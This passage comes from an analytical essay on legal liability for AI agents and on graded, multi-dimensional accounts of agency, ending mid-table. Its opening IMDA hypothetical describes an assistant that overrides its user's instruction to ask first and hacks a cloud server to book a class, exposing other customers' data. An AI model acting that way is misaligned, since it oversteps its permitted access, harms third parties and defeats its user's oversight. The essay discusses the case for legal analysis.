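Some offences require more than recklessness. IMDA gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to book a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The assistant needs her details from a document on a cloud provider's server, which is down for maintenance. Alice has told the assistant to ask before taking any high-impact action. In its written reasoning, the assistant notes this instruction, but also that she is asleep and the class may fill up. It hacks the server, causing further disruption and exposing other customers' data.

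IMDA considers this case only under civil law. If it happened in the United States, a prosecutor would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity over intentional access without authorisation. The Act also covers someone who recklessly causes damage, but only if the unauthorised access was itself intentional.

In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had expected and crashed many machines. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the access, and the Act did not then require him to intend the damage. In Alice's case, nobody intended the access. She was asleep, and even if a court followed the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Perplexity case and decided that she, as the user, had accessed the server, the prosecutor would have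 to show that she did so intentionally.

US courts have not settled how to treat such a case. The case would be easy if Alice had told the assistant to break in, because she would have used it as a tool for her own purpose. A prosecutor might instead accuse the developer of wilful blindness, which courts can treat as knowledge, but a general suspicion that agents sometimes break into computers is far from knowing about this intrusion. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would treat the hack as intended if it was foreseeable. But a court that applied the presumption to a criminal statute could convict someone of an intentional offence for carelessness.

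Legislators could create a separate offence of deploying an inadequately controlled system in a dangerous setting. Gervais and Nay cautiously favour this, and the Model Penal Code already punishes people who recklessly endanger others even if nobody gets hurt. Such an offence would punish a decision that a person made, which would be fairer than pretending that Alice or the developer had chosen to enter the server.

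### How much must anyone foresee?

The cloud provider and its customers might still sue for negligence, which requires no intent. They would have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused a loss that was not too remote. IMDA's working group of more than 20 lawyers and other specialists disagreed about how foreseeability would affect such claims.

A person's duty of care depends partly on whether she could foresee a risk of harm. Compensation depends on whether she could foresee the type of harm, such as financial loss. She can generally be liable without being able to foresee how the harm would come about. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that loses money by stealing from other users' accounts. Its owner may never have imagined the theft, but he could have foreseen financial losses from bad trades, so he may still have to pay compensation.

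Alice's case is harder because identity theft and a damaged server are not obvious risks of booking a class. Some members of the group replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so developers and users can foresee that something unexpected will happen. If that were enough, almost any harm would be foreseeable and the requirement would no longer limit liability. It is more plausible that developers who know their agents sometimes bypass access controls can foresee intrusions as a type of harm, even if they can't predict which server an agent will enter.

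Everyone involved might also have taken reasonable care. The group considered strict liability, which would require one or more companies to pay without proof of fault. Supporters said this would spare victims a costly inquiry into training data and system logs. Opponents said it would treat a company that tested its agent thoroughly the same as one that had not. This objection is weaker than it looks, because careful testing would still save a company money if it led to fewer accidents. The group's other concern, that one agent could cause losses with no clear limit, is harder to answer. Some members suggested capping the amount owed or restricting strict liability to high-risk uses. The paper makes no policy recommendation.

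The assistant's written reasoning could affect who pays. If it accurately shows that the assistant noticed Alice's instruction and overrode it, a more careful instruction would probably have made no difference. That helps Alice and shifts attention to the companies that built the system. But IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, so the court would need other evidence of why the assistant acted as it did.

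## Agency as a profile of several graded capacities

A court must eventually decide whether Alice has to pay for what her assistant did, but the assistant's agency can be described in degrees. An assistant like hers can work without help, change things on other people's computers and plan several steps ahead. Other systems might do each of these to a greater or lesser extent, so several philosophers and computer scientists rate such capacities separately. Together, the ratings make up a system's agency profile.

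### Why think that agency comes in degrees?

The capacities involved in agency come in degrees. Planning, for example, extends only a few seconds ahead in some animals, while a scrub jay hides food to eat much later. Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, estimating the value of possible actions, choosing between them, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. They treat each capacity as a scale that may be continuous, so every system is a point in a seven-dimensional space. A type of agent might then be a cluster of nearby points.

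Chai and Railton give the example of a sponge larva. It has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. A grain of sand might drift along the same path, but it uses no information or energy of its own to get there. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva is an agent, as long as we remember that it has the capacities that make up agency only to a low degree.

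Agency has no obvious starting point in childhood or evolution. A newborn kicks, a baby reaches for a toy, and a ten-year-old negotiates her bedtime, but her parents could not say which day she became an agent. Chai and Railton argue that even a slight ability to reach goals would have helped early organisms survive, so agency could have evolved from parts that were not agents. Organisms with higher profiles could then solve more kinds of problems in more kinds of places. If each generation differed only slightly from the last, there may have been no first agent.

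These examples show that the capacities grew gradually, but agency itself could still have begun at a threshold, just as water warms gradually and boils at a definite temperature. Someone who believes in such a threshold has to say which step in the series mattered more than the rest. The candidates so far include using language, having beliefs and maintaining one's own boundary, and the date of the first agent would vary widely depending on which one is chosen.

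### Longin's scale

The third argument for degrees is that a yes-or-no verdict hides useful differences. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, applies this argument to two familiar definitions. He thinks no AI system is an agent under Davidson's definition, because any intentional states it has come from its developers rather than from within the system. Under the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, he thinks all AI systems are agents. Each definition therefore puts a humanoid robot and a medical diagnosis program in the same category.

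Longin proposes a scale with a fixed number of steps, with the least demanding definition of agency at the bottom, Davidson's at the top, and other sets of criteria in between. For a middle step, he suggests the "minimal theory of mind", which Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly developed to explain how young children and apes can predict what others will do without understanding what a belief is.

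Suppose a child watches a woman put her keys in a drawer and leave the room, and then sees someone else move the keys to a box. If the child keeps track of what the woman wants and where she last saw the keys, the child can expect her to go to the drawer. Longin thinks that few AI systems do anything like this. Some older programs record the state of the world and pursue goals, but they do not infer what others are trying to do.

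The bottom and the middle of the scale are both open to question. At the bottom, Longin takes every AI system to meet Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, but they would deny this because Longin counts any programmed goal as one of the system's own norms. In the middle, it is unclear why understanding others should make something more of an agent, since a solitary animal might plan its own hunts well without ever tracking what another animal has seen.

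A single scale also works only if anything that reaches a higher step meets the criteria for the lower ones. A program could predict perfectly where people will look for their keys and still fail to maintain its own boundary, while a bacterium maintains its boundary but can't make such predictions. Rating the two abilities separately avoids ranking one above the other.

### Symons and Abumusab against thresholds

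Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, object to threshold accounts partly because they handle cases such as infants, dolphins and bonobos badly. They also argue that looking for one sharp line gets in the way of practical questions about technology. They note that one AI textbook counts worms, thermostats, aeroplanes and countries as agents, while the usual philosophical definitions exclude most of what engineers call agents. Neither approach helps someone who wants to know what a particular machine can do.

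Their main example is a Tesla that has an accident while its software is steering. To divide the blame between the driver and the developers, an investigator has to separate the car's decisions from the driver's. She also needs to know where the software is reliable, since it may work well on a motorway and badly in a crowded city centre.

Symons and Abumusab distinguish kinds of agency as well as degrees. A self-driving car may steer very accurately but be almost unable to deal with people. A human driver usually knows the local customs, such as whether to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance past in a narrow street. Pedestrians in Lisbon might expect this, whereas pedestrians in San Francisco might find it alarming.

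Symons and Abumusab also discuss anti-lock brakes. When sensors show that a wheel is about to lock, a control unit releases and reapplies the pressure on that brake, faster than the driver could notice. The driver chose to brake, but she can't be morally responsible for each of these adjustments. They conclude that we can't assign responsibility by looking only for the kind of agency found in human psychology.

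The brake example also shows a weakness in the argument, because an investigator can find out what she needs to know, namely what controlled the wheels at each moment, without deciding that the control unit has a small degree of agency. She would ask the same sort of question about a burst pipe. The car examples therefore support describing a machine's capacities separately, but they don't show whether those capacities are degrees of agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply to Symons and Abumusab by keeping a threshold for agency, because they think that having some agent-like qualities differs in kind from being an agent.

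### Dung's five dimensions

Dung gives a more detailed account, in which agency has five dimensions. Most of them have a minimal form and a more demanding one.

| Dimension | Minimal form | High form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks or maintains certain states in many situations, so that attributing goals to it helps to predict it | Chooses actions by the value of their expected outcomes (goal-directed control) |
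| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour | Also relies more on what it has learned than on what evolution or a designer built in |
| Efficacy | Affects an environment in pursuit of its goals, perhaps only a virtual one or with a person supervising | Succeeds in the physical world without human help or monitoring |
| Planning | Has learned that one outcome can be a means to a later one | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
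| Intentionality | Acts for reasons of its own, which requires at least beliefs | Reflects on its reasons, and endorses or rejects them |

The minimal forms of these capacities, except intentionality, require little. All animals are at least minimally autonomous because they start moving by themselves, whereas a television needs someone to turn it on. A cat is highly autonomous because it behaves flexibly and acquires new preferences during its life. Planning has to involve learning, so an insect that built its nest by following a fixed inborn sequence would not be planning.

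Dung treats efficacy, the ability to affect the world, as one of five dimensions of agency. He says that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, are agents who rate highly on the other four dimensions, but that their agency is diminished because they lack efficacy. He does not say this of people with paralysed legs, who have many other ways to affect the world.

Dung holds that a system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to score above zero on any other dimension of agency. A robot that chooses every movement at random may knock over a vase without anyone starting or helping it, but its activity serves no purpose, so on his account it is not an agent at all. His account therefore sets a threshold for agency, above which agency varies in several ways.

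The threshold is hard to locate in some cases because Dung uses Dennett's test for minimal goals. He says that a pocket calculator has no goals because it doesn't keep seeking out any state, but that we can best predict a large language model's behavior by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. It is hard to see why predicting accurately is a goal and adding accurately is not, since each system is given an input and produces the output that its rule makes right or likely.

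### The six virtues

Dung defends his account as useful and claims six virtues for it. The first two are that it allows agency to have different origins, such as evolution or engineering, and to exist in different materials, such as neurons or silicon. The third is that it keeps agency distinct from intelligence and consciousness, since a bacterium can be a minimal agent without seeming to be intelligent or conscious. The fourth is that it fits established usage, because each dimension comes from earlier work on agency.

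The fifth virtue is determinacy, which means that the account gives definite answers about most systems and that researchers can test those answers. They can run a test like Adams and Dickinson's for goal-directed control, or examine how a program works. AlphaGo simulates possible continuations of a game, so it can plan to some extent. A chatbot that can't carry knowledge from one conversation to the next can do little long-term planning.

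The sixth is informativeness. A definition that covers only humans, or nearly every animal and AI system, can't capture the differences among the systems it groups together. A profile can show that one system plans better and another acts more independently.

Someone who thinks that only living things can act will see the first two virtues as faults. Dung answers that an account that rules out artificial agents in advance can't explain how AI systems differ in agency. He allows that research might still show that agency depends on biology. He does not say whether the usefulness of his account is evidence that it is true, or whether an account of agency only needs to be useful.

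A more serious problem is that these virtues are not unique to Dung's five dimensions. A list with memory in place of efficacy would probably have all six virtues too. His defence therefore supports profiles in general better than it supports his own list.

### Is a program more of an agent than a bacterium?

Suppose we rate two systems on each of Dung's dimensions, giving 0 if the capacity is absent, 1 for its minimal form and 2 for its high form. The first is a hypothetical program that has learned to play a game. It predicts where its moves will lead and plans far ahead, but acts only inside the game and can't reflect on its reasons. The second is a bacterium, which swims towards food in the physical world without anyone's help but can't plan.

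| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing learner | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Bacterium | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

According to Dung, one system literally has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The learner scores higher than the bacterium on goal-directedness and planning but lower on efficacy, so neither has more agency than the other. A cat scores at least as high as the bacterium on every dimension and higher on some, so it has more agency.

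This rule avoids arbitrary choices, but it rules out some comparisons that seem easy. A man with locked-in syndrome would score 2 on everything except efficacy, where he would score 0. The bacterium scores higher than he does on efficacy, so under the rule we can't say that he has more agency than a bacterium. Dung could reply that we can still say he is far ahead in the other four respects, which may be all we need to know.

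Longer lists make the problem worse. If we drew two profiles at random, with three equally likely ratings on each of five dimensions, one would have more agency than the other about a quarter of the time. With Chai and Railton's seven capacities, the proportion would fall to about one in nine. Real capacities often occur together, so the true proportions are probably higher.

Adding up the ratings would always give an answer, and with equal weights the learner wins by 6 to 4. But someone might care more about efficacy, perhaps because she is worried about physical damage. If *w* is the number of times she counts it, the totals are:

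$$\text{learner}=5+w\qquad\qquad\text{bacterium}=2+2w$$

The two are tied at 8 when *w* is 3. If she gives efficacy a weight of 5, the bacterium scores higher, 12 to 10. The ratings don't determine which weight is correct.

Even choosing a weight would not solve the problem, because the ratings are ordinal. They rank the forms of a capacity without measuring the distances between them. If we relabeled high efficacy as 5 and left every other rating alone, the order on each dimension would stay the same, but the bacterium would now score higher, 7 to 6.

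The dimensions also have no common unit. A 2 for planning and a 2 for efficacy both mean "high", but they aren't equal amounts of anything. Decathlon officials can add up results from running, jumping and throwing because they measure times and distances, then convert them into points using agreed tables. Researchers on agency have no comparable measurements for most of these dimensions, and agreeing on a conversion table would mean deciding what to value as well as what to measure. Chiappetta and Mahari's average of five scores for functional intentionality has the same weakness.

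### Other lists of dimensions

Some authors designed their lists for AI systems, with more practical aims. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) aims to anticipate harm from systems that their developers do not fully control. It deliberately avoids a yes-or-no definition of agency and names four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination. One is underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how.

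Chan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a literature review. Someone who uses a search engine still has to choose the search terms, read the papers and write up the results. A more agentic system would need only the topic. By contrast, a factory robot may run for a long time with no operator, but it works only inside the factory and affects only the product it is making. They call the robot autonomous but deny that it has agency.

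Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, take four dimensions from seven definitions in computer science and rate each dimension from 0 to 5. Their autonomy scale, adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars, runs from a system that depends entirely on the person in charge to one that performs every task without oversight.

Once a system meets the minimum requirements, Bent rates its "agenticness" as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions. A standard robot vacuum is at the threshold level for goals and for interaction with its environment, because it pursues a single aim in simple ways. It reaches the intermediate level for autonomy and temporal coherence (keeping track of things over time), because it stores a map and returns to its charger. Learning is its weakest dimension, because it does not get better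 at cleaning.

| What the dimension concerns | Dung | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for guidance | Autonomy | Underspecification | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Effect on surroundings | Efficacy | Directness of impact | Efficacy | Environmental interaction |
| Pursuit of goals | Goal-directedness | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal complexity |
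| Activity over time | Planning | Long-term planning | Part of goal complexity | Temporal coherence |
| Learning | Part of autonomy | None | None | Learning and adaptation |
| Range of tasks | None | None | Generality | None |
| Acting for reasons | Intentionality | None | None | None |

The rows match only roughly. Chan and colleagues say that what others call autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact but also overlaps with their other three characteristics.

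### What regulators could do with a profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think that each dimension raises its own questions for people who oversee AI systems. A system's autonomy helps determine how closely people should watch it. Periodic reviews may be enough for a system that performs a single automated task, whereas a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy indicates how much damage a system could do, so an agent that controls a power station needs stricter safety measures than one confined to a simulation.

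Goal complexity affects how easily people can check that a system does what they want. They can compare a program's summary of a document with one that a person wrote, but a long plan that balances several aims is much harder to assess. Generality affects whether rules for one industry are enough, since a more general system could cause problems in many industries at once.

Adding up a system's ratings would be of little use, because systems with similar totals can need different rules. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving car at 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and 2 for generality. They rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, at 3 for autonomy, efficacy and generality, and 4 for goal complexity, when it has tools. The totals would be 14 and 13, but the car needs road safety rules and the language model needs limits on what it can do with a computer.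 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not add the ratings up, and they recommend reassessing a system whenever its tools, memory or uses change, since the same language model can have a different profile in each product.

However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rating for efficacy combines two ordinal scales: the size of an agent's impact on its environment, and whether that environment is simulated, "mediated" (people have to act on the agent's output) or physical. A system that can only observe gets a 0. Otherwise, each step up on either scale adds one level, so a robot with limited impact on the physical world gets a 3, and so does an adviser with moderate influence through other people. A regulator who saw only the 3 could not tell which of the two she was dealing with. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that the weights may need to change for particular uses.

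### One thing or several?

Accounts that use similar names in the table can still disagree about which facts should count towards a capacity, even when they agree about what a system does. For example, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5, an early chat model, a 2 for autonomy because it composes its own replies, and a 2 for efficacy because it can influence what people think and do. Dung denies that such a model has even minimal autonomy or efficacy, because it waits for a prompt and people have to act on its answers.

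The overlap between the lists is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists are not independent. Dung takes efficacy and the definition of planning from Chan and colleagues, and Bent builds on their work too. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) chooses its three dimensions because they appear most often in the literature. Such lists show what researchers have associated with agency, but testing whether the dimensions measure one underlying quantity would require rating many different systems and checking whether the ratings rise and fall together.

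Bent gives some reasons to expect these capacities to increase together. A system that remembers more can learn more, and one that learns more can pursue more complex goals. But capacities can support one another without being the same thing. Dung regards his last four dimensions as conceptually independent, so a system could in principle be high on any of them and low on the rest.

Chai and Railton suggest a more modest kind of unity, in which their seven capacities belong together because they jointly let a system pursue a goal over time and in changing circumstances. This would explain why the lists include planning and learning but not weight. It would also explain why Dung requires at least a minimal goal, since the other capacities contribute to agency by helping a system pursue one.

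Generality fits this explanation less well. A bird that can crack only one kind of seed may pursue its goal as persistently as a bird that eats anything, so it seems odd to call it less of an agent. Generality may instead belong to intelligence, and Dung expects planning to be closely associated with general intelligence as well. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* tries to separate agency from intelligence by using preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence.

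Some lists differ in the kind of thing they assess. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) looks for intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation, each in the person, in the chatbot and in the two together. Fourie sorts agency into eight types, according to whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This classification includes no ratings, so a high score on another list would not show which type a system belongs to.

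The same change can also count against agency on one list and in favor of it on another. Suppose the expense-filing agent has always preferred the cheapest hotel, but decides on reflection that this preference gives too little weight to employees' safety, and gives it up. A list that includes preference rigidity would count the change against its agency, whereas Dung would treat the ability to make such a change as a sign of the highest form of agency.

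## Objections to degrees, and how yes-or-no decisions are made

A profile that rates a scrub jay and a woman on the same planning scale assumes that they share a capacity and that she has more of it. Some philosophers deny this. They think the ability to reflect on reasons changes what it is for her to plan, want or even see something, so her agency differs in kind from the bird's.

### Does reflection change everything else?

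Boyle (2012), in *Additive Theories of Rationality*, criticises "additive" theories, which explain perceiving and desiring without mentioning reasons, then add rational thought as a separate capacity that monitors and regulates them. Suppose a woman and her dog both see a sandwich and want it. On an additive theory, they see and want it in much the same way, but she has a separate capacity to approve the desire or block it. Dung's profile looks additive because it lists reflection on reasons as one item among several and treats planning as independent of it.

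Boyle describes two problems with this picture, which resemble classic objections to Descartes's separation of mind and body. The "Interaction Problem" is how the supervisor could affect the desire in the right way. If the woman realises that the sandwich belongs to a colleague, she may stop seeing it as lunch. She doesn't have to restrain a craving from outside, as she restrains the dog by its lead. But if her desires are independent of her reason, it is hard to see how her reason could do more than restrain them from outside. The "Unity Problem" is why she should think of the animal that sees and wants the sandwich as "I" rather than "it", if all she does is oversee it.

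Boyle prefers a "transformative" theory. In *Essentially Rational Animals*, he says that rationality transforms all our principal mental powers and makes our minds different in kind from those of nonrational animals. On this view, the woman's desire, unlike the dog's, is already a response to what seems worth having.

One reply is that some other animals can reflect too. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) distinguish responding to evidence without thinking about it from reflective responsiveness, which requires thought about the evidence itself. A gazelle that sees no predators at a waterhole believes that it is safe to drink, and runs when it hears a rustle in the bushes. It can do this without reflecting. To test for reflective responsiveness, Melis and Monsó propose using information that undermines earlier evidence without supporting the opposite conclusion.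 For example, if the gazelle learned that the wind had caused the rustle, the rustle would no longer be a reason to run, even though the gazelle would have learned nothing new about lions. They think that experiments suggest some species can use information of this kind.

Chimpanzees provide some of the more recent evidence. According to the University of St Andrews' summary of the research (2025), researchers gave chimpanzees strong or weak evidence that a box contained food, for example by showing them the inside or shaking the box, and then gave them stronger or weaker evidence about a second box. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues report that the animals changed their minds when the new evidence was stronger and kept to their first belief when it was weaker. They conclude that chimpanzees represent and weigh evidence. These choices alone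 could have a simpler explanation, since an animal that just trusts its eyes more than its ears would often choose the same way. Niederl, who challenges Melis and Monsó's test but shares their general aim, suggests looking more broadly for responses to higher-order reasons (reasons that bear on other reasons).

Evidence of self-consciousness can come from how an animal reasons about what to do, as well as from its beliefs. *Practically Rational Animals* (Hegarty, 2025) argues that if an animal reasons its way to a new means of getting what it wants, it is probably self-conscious. This would count against the view that self-consciousness requires a concept of oneself as a thinker.

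But Boyle could accept all of this and still hold that a difference in kind separates us from the gazelle. If chimpanzees reflect, they may belong on our side of it. *Transformative Theories of Rationality* challenges the difference more directly, at least for perception, by arguing that nonrational animals either perceive in precisely the sense that we do or do not perceive at all. Someone could make the same argument about pursuing a goal.

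But it doesn't follow that capacities of different kinds can't be compared. A sparrow and an aeroplane fly by different means, but we can still measure which flies further. Similarly, we can compare how far ahead a scrub jay and a woman plan, even if Boyle is right about her mind. Defenders of degrees would only have to give up the claim that reflective agency is just more of what the jay has.

### Whether and how much

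Graded accounts of agency often still contain a yes-or-no question. Dung requires at least a minimal goal, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say an entity without a goal is not an agent. They say the same of an entity that can't influence its environment, although their efficacy scale gives a 0 to "AI agents" that only observe. A critic can therefore object that even if agency comes in degrees, we still have to ask whether something has any.

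Whether something with only a little agency counts as an agent depends on what kind of graded word "agent" is. A towel is wet if it holds even a little water, but having a little height doesn't make a person tall. If "agent" works like "wet", as it does for Dung, anything with more than zero agency is an agent, including a bacterium. If it works like "tall", a bacterium could have some agency without being an agent, and the threshold could depend on the comparison group, just as a height that is tall for a ten-year-old is short for a basketball player.

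Neither reading settles whether the thermostat has a goal. Functionalists and enactivists disagree about what gives a system any agency at all, and a more detailed scale for systems that have some won't resolve that. The objection is right about this, though degrees can still show how a cat's agency differs from a woman's.

### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle argue in *Agents without Agency* that agency arises in social relations, when people treat something as an agent and hold it accountable. They reject the assumption, shared by both sides of that debate, that agency belongs to an individual. On their view, Chan and colleagues' talk of systems with "increasing agency" makes no sense. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured".

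Timaite and Castelle draw partly on linguistics. In some languages, speakers mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", so their grammar gives clues about whom they regard as an agent. They also cite a study in which some people came to regard a chatbot as an agent and others did not. They think researchers should ask when and why people make such attributions, which the sociologist Fabian Anicker and his colleagues call the "social licensing" of agency.

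A related view treats agency as shared between people and their tools. The sociologist Bruno Latour counted anything that makes a difference as an actor, including hammers and door closers. Timaite and Castelle think this view neglects power and accountability. They cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who warned that attributing agency to things can draw attention away from the people responsible.

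The main difficulty for the social view is that attributions can be wrong. If crows or neighbours mistake a scarecrow for a farmer, there is still nobody guarding the field. A castaway who builds a raft acts even if everyone else believes she is dead. Timaite and Castelle could reply that being accountable, unlike building a raft, depends on how other people treat you. That seems right, but it makes their view more convincing about moral and legal standing than about whether something acts.

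Even if agency depends on relationships, it could still come in degrees. A person's weight depends on whether she is on the Earth or the Moon, and we can measure it in both places. We could likewise rate a driver together with her car's software, then rate each alone, and expect three different profiles.

Timaite and Castelle also worry that companies will blame "agents" for harm the companies caused. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot shows this worry is reasonable. But a company could also misuse the view that agency belongs to arrangements by claiming that responsibility lies with a network of suppliers, users and machines in which no one in particular decided anything.

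### Half sure and half an agent

A doctor may be only half sure that an unresponsive patient can follow what she says and make plans. She thinks he may have these abilities in full or not at all, so she doesn't conclude that he is half an agent. Another patient is awake but confused, and she knows he can answer simple questions but can't plan his day.

Suppose, to simplify, that agency is measured on a single scale from 0 to 1. The confused patient is at 0.5. The unresponsive patient is equally likely to be at 0 or at 1, so the doctor's average estimate for him is also 0.5. A brain scan might move that estimate almost to 0 or 1, but a scan of the confused patient should leave his rating where it is.

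The difference also affects decisions. The confused patient certainly meets a rule that requires a rating of 0.4 and certainly fails one that requires 0.6. The unresponsive patient has an even chance of meeting either rule.

English civil courts treat uncertainty and degree differently as well. If a judge thinks it 60 per cent likely that a driver caused a crash, the driver has to pay for the whole loss. If she finds both the driver and the victim at fault, and puts the driver's share at 60 per cent, the driver pays 60 per cent of the loss.

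Orseau and colleagues' method gave a probability of 82 per cent that the robot on the grid was pursuing a goal. This figure expressed uncertainty of the first sort and didn't measure the degree to which the robot had a goal.

### How English law draws lines

A child under 10 in England and Wales can't be guilty of a crime. Children's understanding and self-control develop over many years, but the law uses age instead because a court can check it from a birth certificate. The minimum age is 12 in Scotland and 14 in Germany.

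Until Parliament abolished the requirement in 1998, English prosecutors also had to prove that a child aged 10 to 13 knew her act was seriously wrong. A court must still find that she had the state of mind the offence requires, such as an intention to steal, but it no longer asks separately whether she was mature enough to be responsible.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales from the age of 16, sets no such fixed line. It presumes that people can make their own decisions. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it long enough, use or weigh it, and communicate her choice.

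People can do each of these more or less well, but a person has capacity if they can do all four well enough for the decision at hand. A man with dementia may be able to choose a coat but not to weigh the consequences of selling his house. An unwise choice doesn't by itself show that he lacks capacity.

In a 1994 case that helped shape this approach, a man with paranoid schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. He had delusions of an international career in medicine, but the judge decided that he understood the treatment and the risk of dying without it, so he was entitled to refuse. Blinking can count as communication under the 2005 Act, so someone with locked-in syndrome can have full capacity despite rating very low on Dung's dimension of efficacy.

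Under the defence of diminished responsibility, a defendant is guilty of manslaughter instead of murder if an abnormality of mental functioning, caused by a recognised medical condition, helps to explain the killing and substantially impaired his ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgement or control himself. These abilities come in degrees, and the word "substantially" sets the threshold. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court held that an impairment isn't substantial merely because it is more than trivial.

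The jury has to choose between murder and manslaughter, but the sentence can again reflect degrees. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence, whereas a judge sentencing someone for manslaughter can consider how much responsibility the offender retained.

### Why the line moves

A parliament choosing an age of criminal responsibility might know how many children of each age understand the seriousness of a crime, but it can't test every child who comes before a court. It can err by holding a child responsible who doesn't understand, or by exempting one who does. The following numbers are invented.

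| Age | Children in 100 who understand | Cost of exempting all 100 | Cost of holding all responsible, if both errors are equally bad | If wrongly holding a child responsible is 3 times as bad | If it is 9 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 180 | 540 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 120 | 360 |
| 12 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 180 |
| 14 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 15 | 45 |

If wrongly holding a child responsible is as bad as wrongly excusing one, holding children responsible becomes the better policy at age 10. If it is three times as bad, the age rises to 12, and if it is nine times as bad, to 14. Three parliaments could therefore agree completely about how children develop and still choose different ages.

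In general, if *s* is the share who understand and *w* is how many times worse it is to hold a child responsible wrongly than to exempt her wrongly, holding children of that age responsible costs less when:

$$w(1-s)<s,\qquad\text{or}\qquad s>\frac{w}{1+w}$$

A fixed age still gets many individual cases wrong. Of every 100 children aged 10, 40 don't understand, and even the parliament that thinks the errors equally bad would hold them responsible. Testing each child would reduce these errors, but it would take time, and judges might mistake articulate children for mature ones. Individual assessment makes more sense for a man who may lose control of his house, since his age is a poor guide to whether he can decide to sell it.

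Different purposes can justify different thresholds for the same person. In England, a girl can be convicted of theft at 10 but generally can't make a valid will until she is 18. These two ages are hard to defend by the harm that errors cause, because convicting a child who didn't understand what she did seems worse than making a mature child wait to write a will. Defenders of the low age can point out that youth courts aim to prevent further offending and that early intervention may help the child, but these are better reasons for offering her help than for convicting her.

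### Drawing lines for AI systems

The European Union's AI Act uses autonomy mainly as a threshold for what counts as an AI system. It defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude systems that work only with full manual human involvement, but a system can qualify even if a person has to supply every input. The chat model meets this part of the definition because the user asks the question without dictating the answer.

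A thermostat can run for years without anyone touching it, so the Act's autonomy requirement alone wouldn't exclude it. But the Act also requires an AI system to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, and a simple thermostat only follows a rule its designers wrote.

Above this low threshold, most of the Act's duties depend on what people use a system for. Software that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk even if it does nothing until a recruiter clicks a button, while an agent that files expense claims all day probably isn't. But the level of autonomy still matters for high-risk systems, because the Act requires human oversight to suit a system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

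Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale describes the levels in more detail.

| Level | What the system can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the person in charge dictates | None |
| 1 | Performs one automated task, while the person directly oversees the rest | None |
| 2 | Performs a range of tasks, while the person stays ready to take over | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| 3 | Performs most tasks, but needs the person's input for critical decisions | AlphaGo; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
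| 4 | Performs all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Waymo's self-driving car |
| 5 | Performs all tasks without oversight | None |

They want stronger oversight at higher levels. They consider level 5 undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are limited and reliably aligned with what people want.

The levels are hard to use for setting oversight because they partly describe the oversight a system already has. If a company stops asking an employee to approve important expense claims, its agent may move from level 3 to level 4 without any change to the program. The higher level would call for more oversight, but restoring the employee's approval would move the agent back to level 3. Regulators could avoid this circularity by recording what a system can do alone separately from what its owner lets it do alone.

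An agent's level of autonomy is also a poor guide to how much harm an error would do. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both at level 3, but AlphaGo can only lose a game, while a model with tools can change things on other computers. For the expense-filing agent, the most useful threshold for checking a claim may be an amount of money. Suppose an employee's check costs £2 and catches every error, and the agent gets one claim in a hundred wrong, losing the whole sum each time. Checking is then worthwhile only for claims above £200. If the agent improves to one error in a thousand, the threshold rises to £2,000.

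Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard draw lines between AI systems by asking how risky each system is and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for it. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports that they adapted the idea from medieval English law about animals.

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
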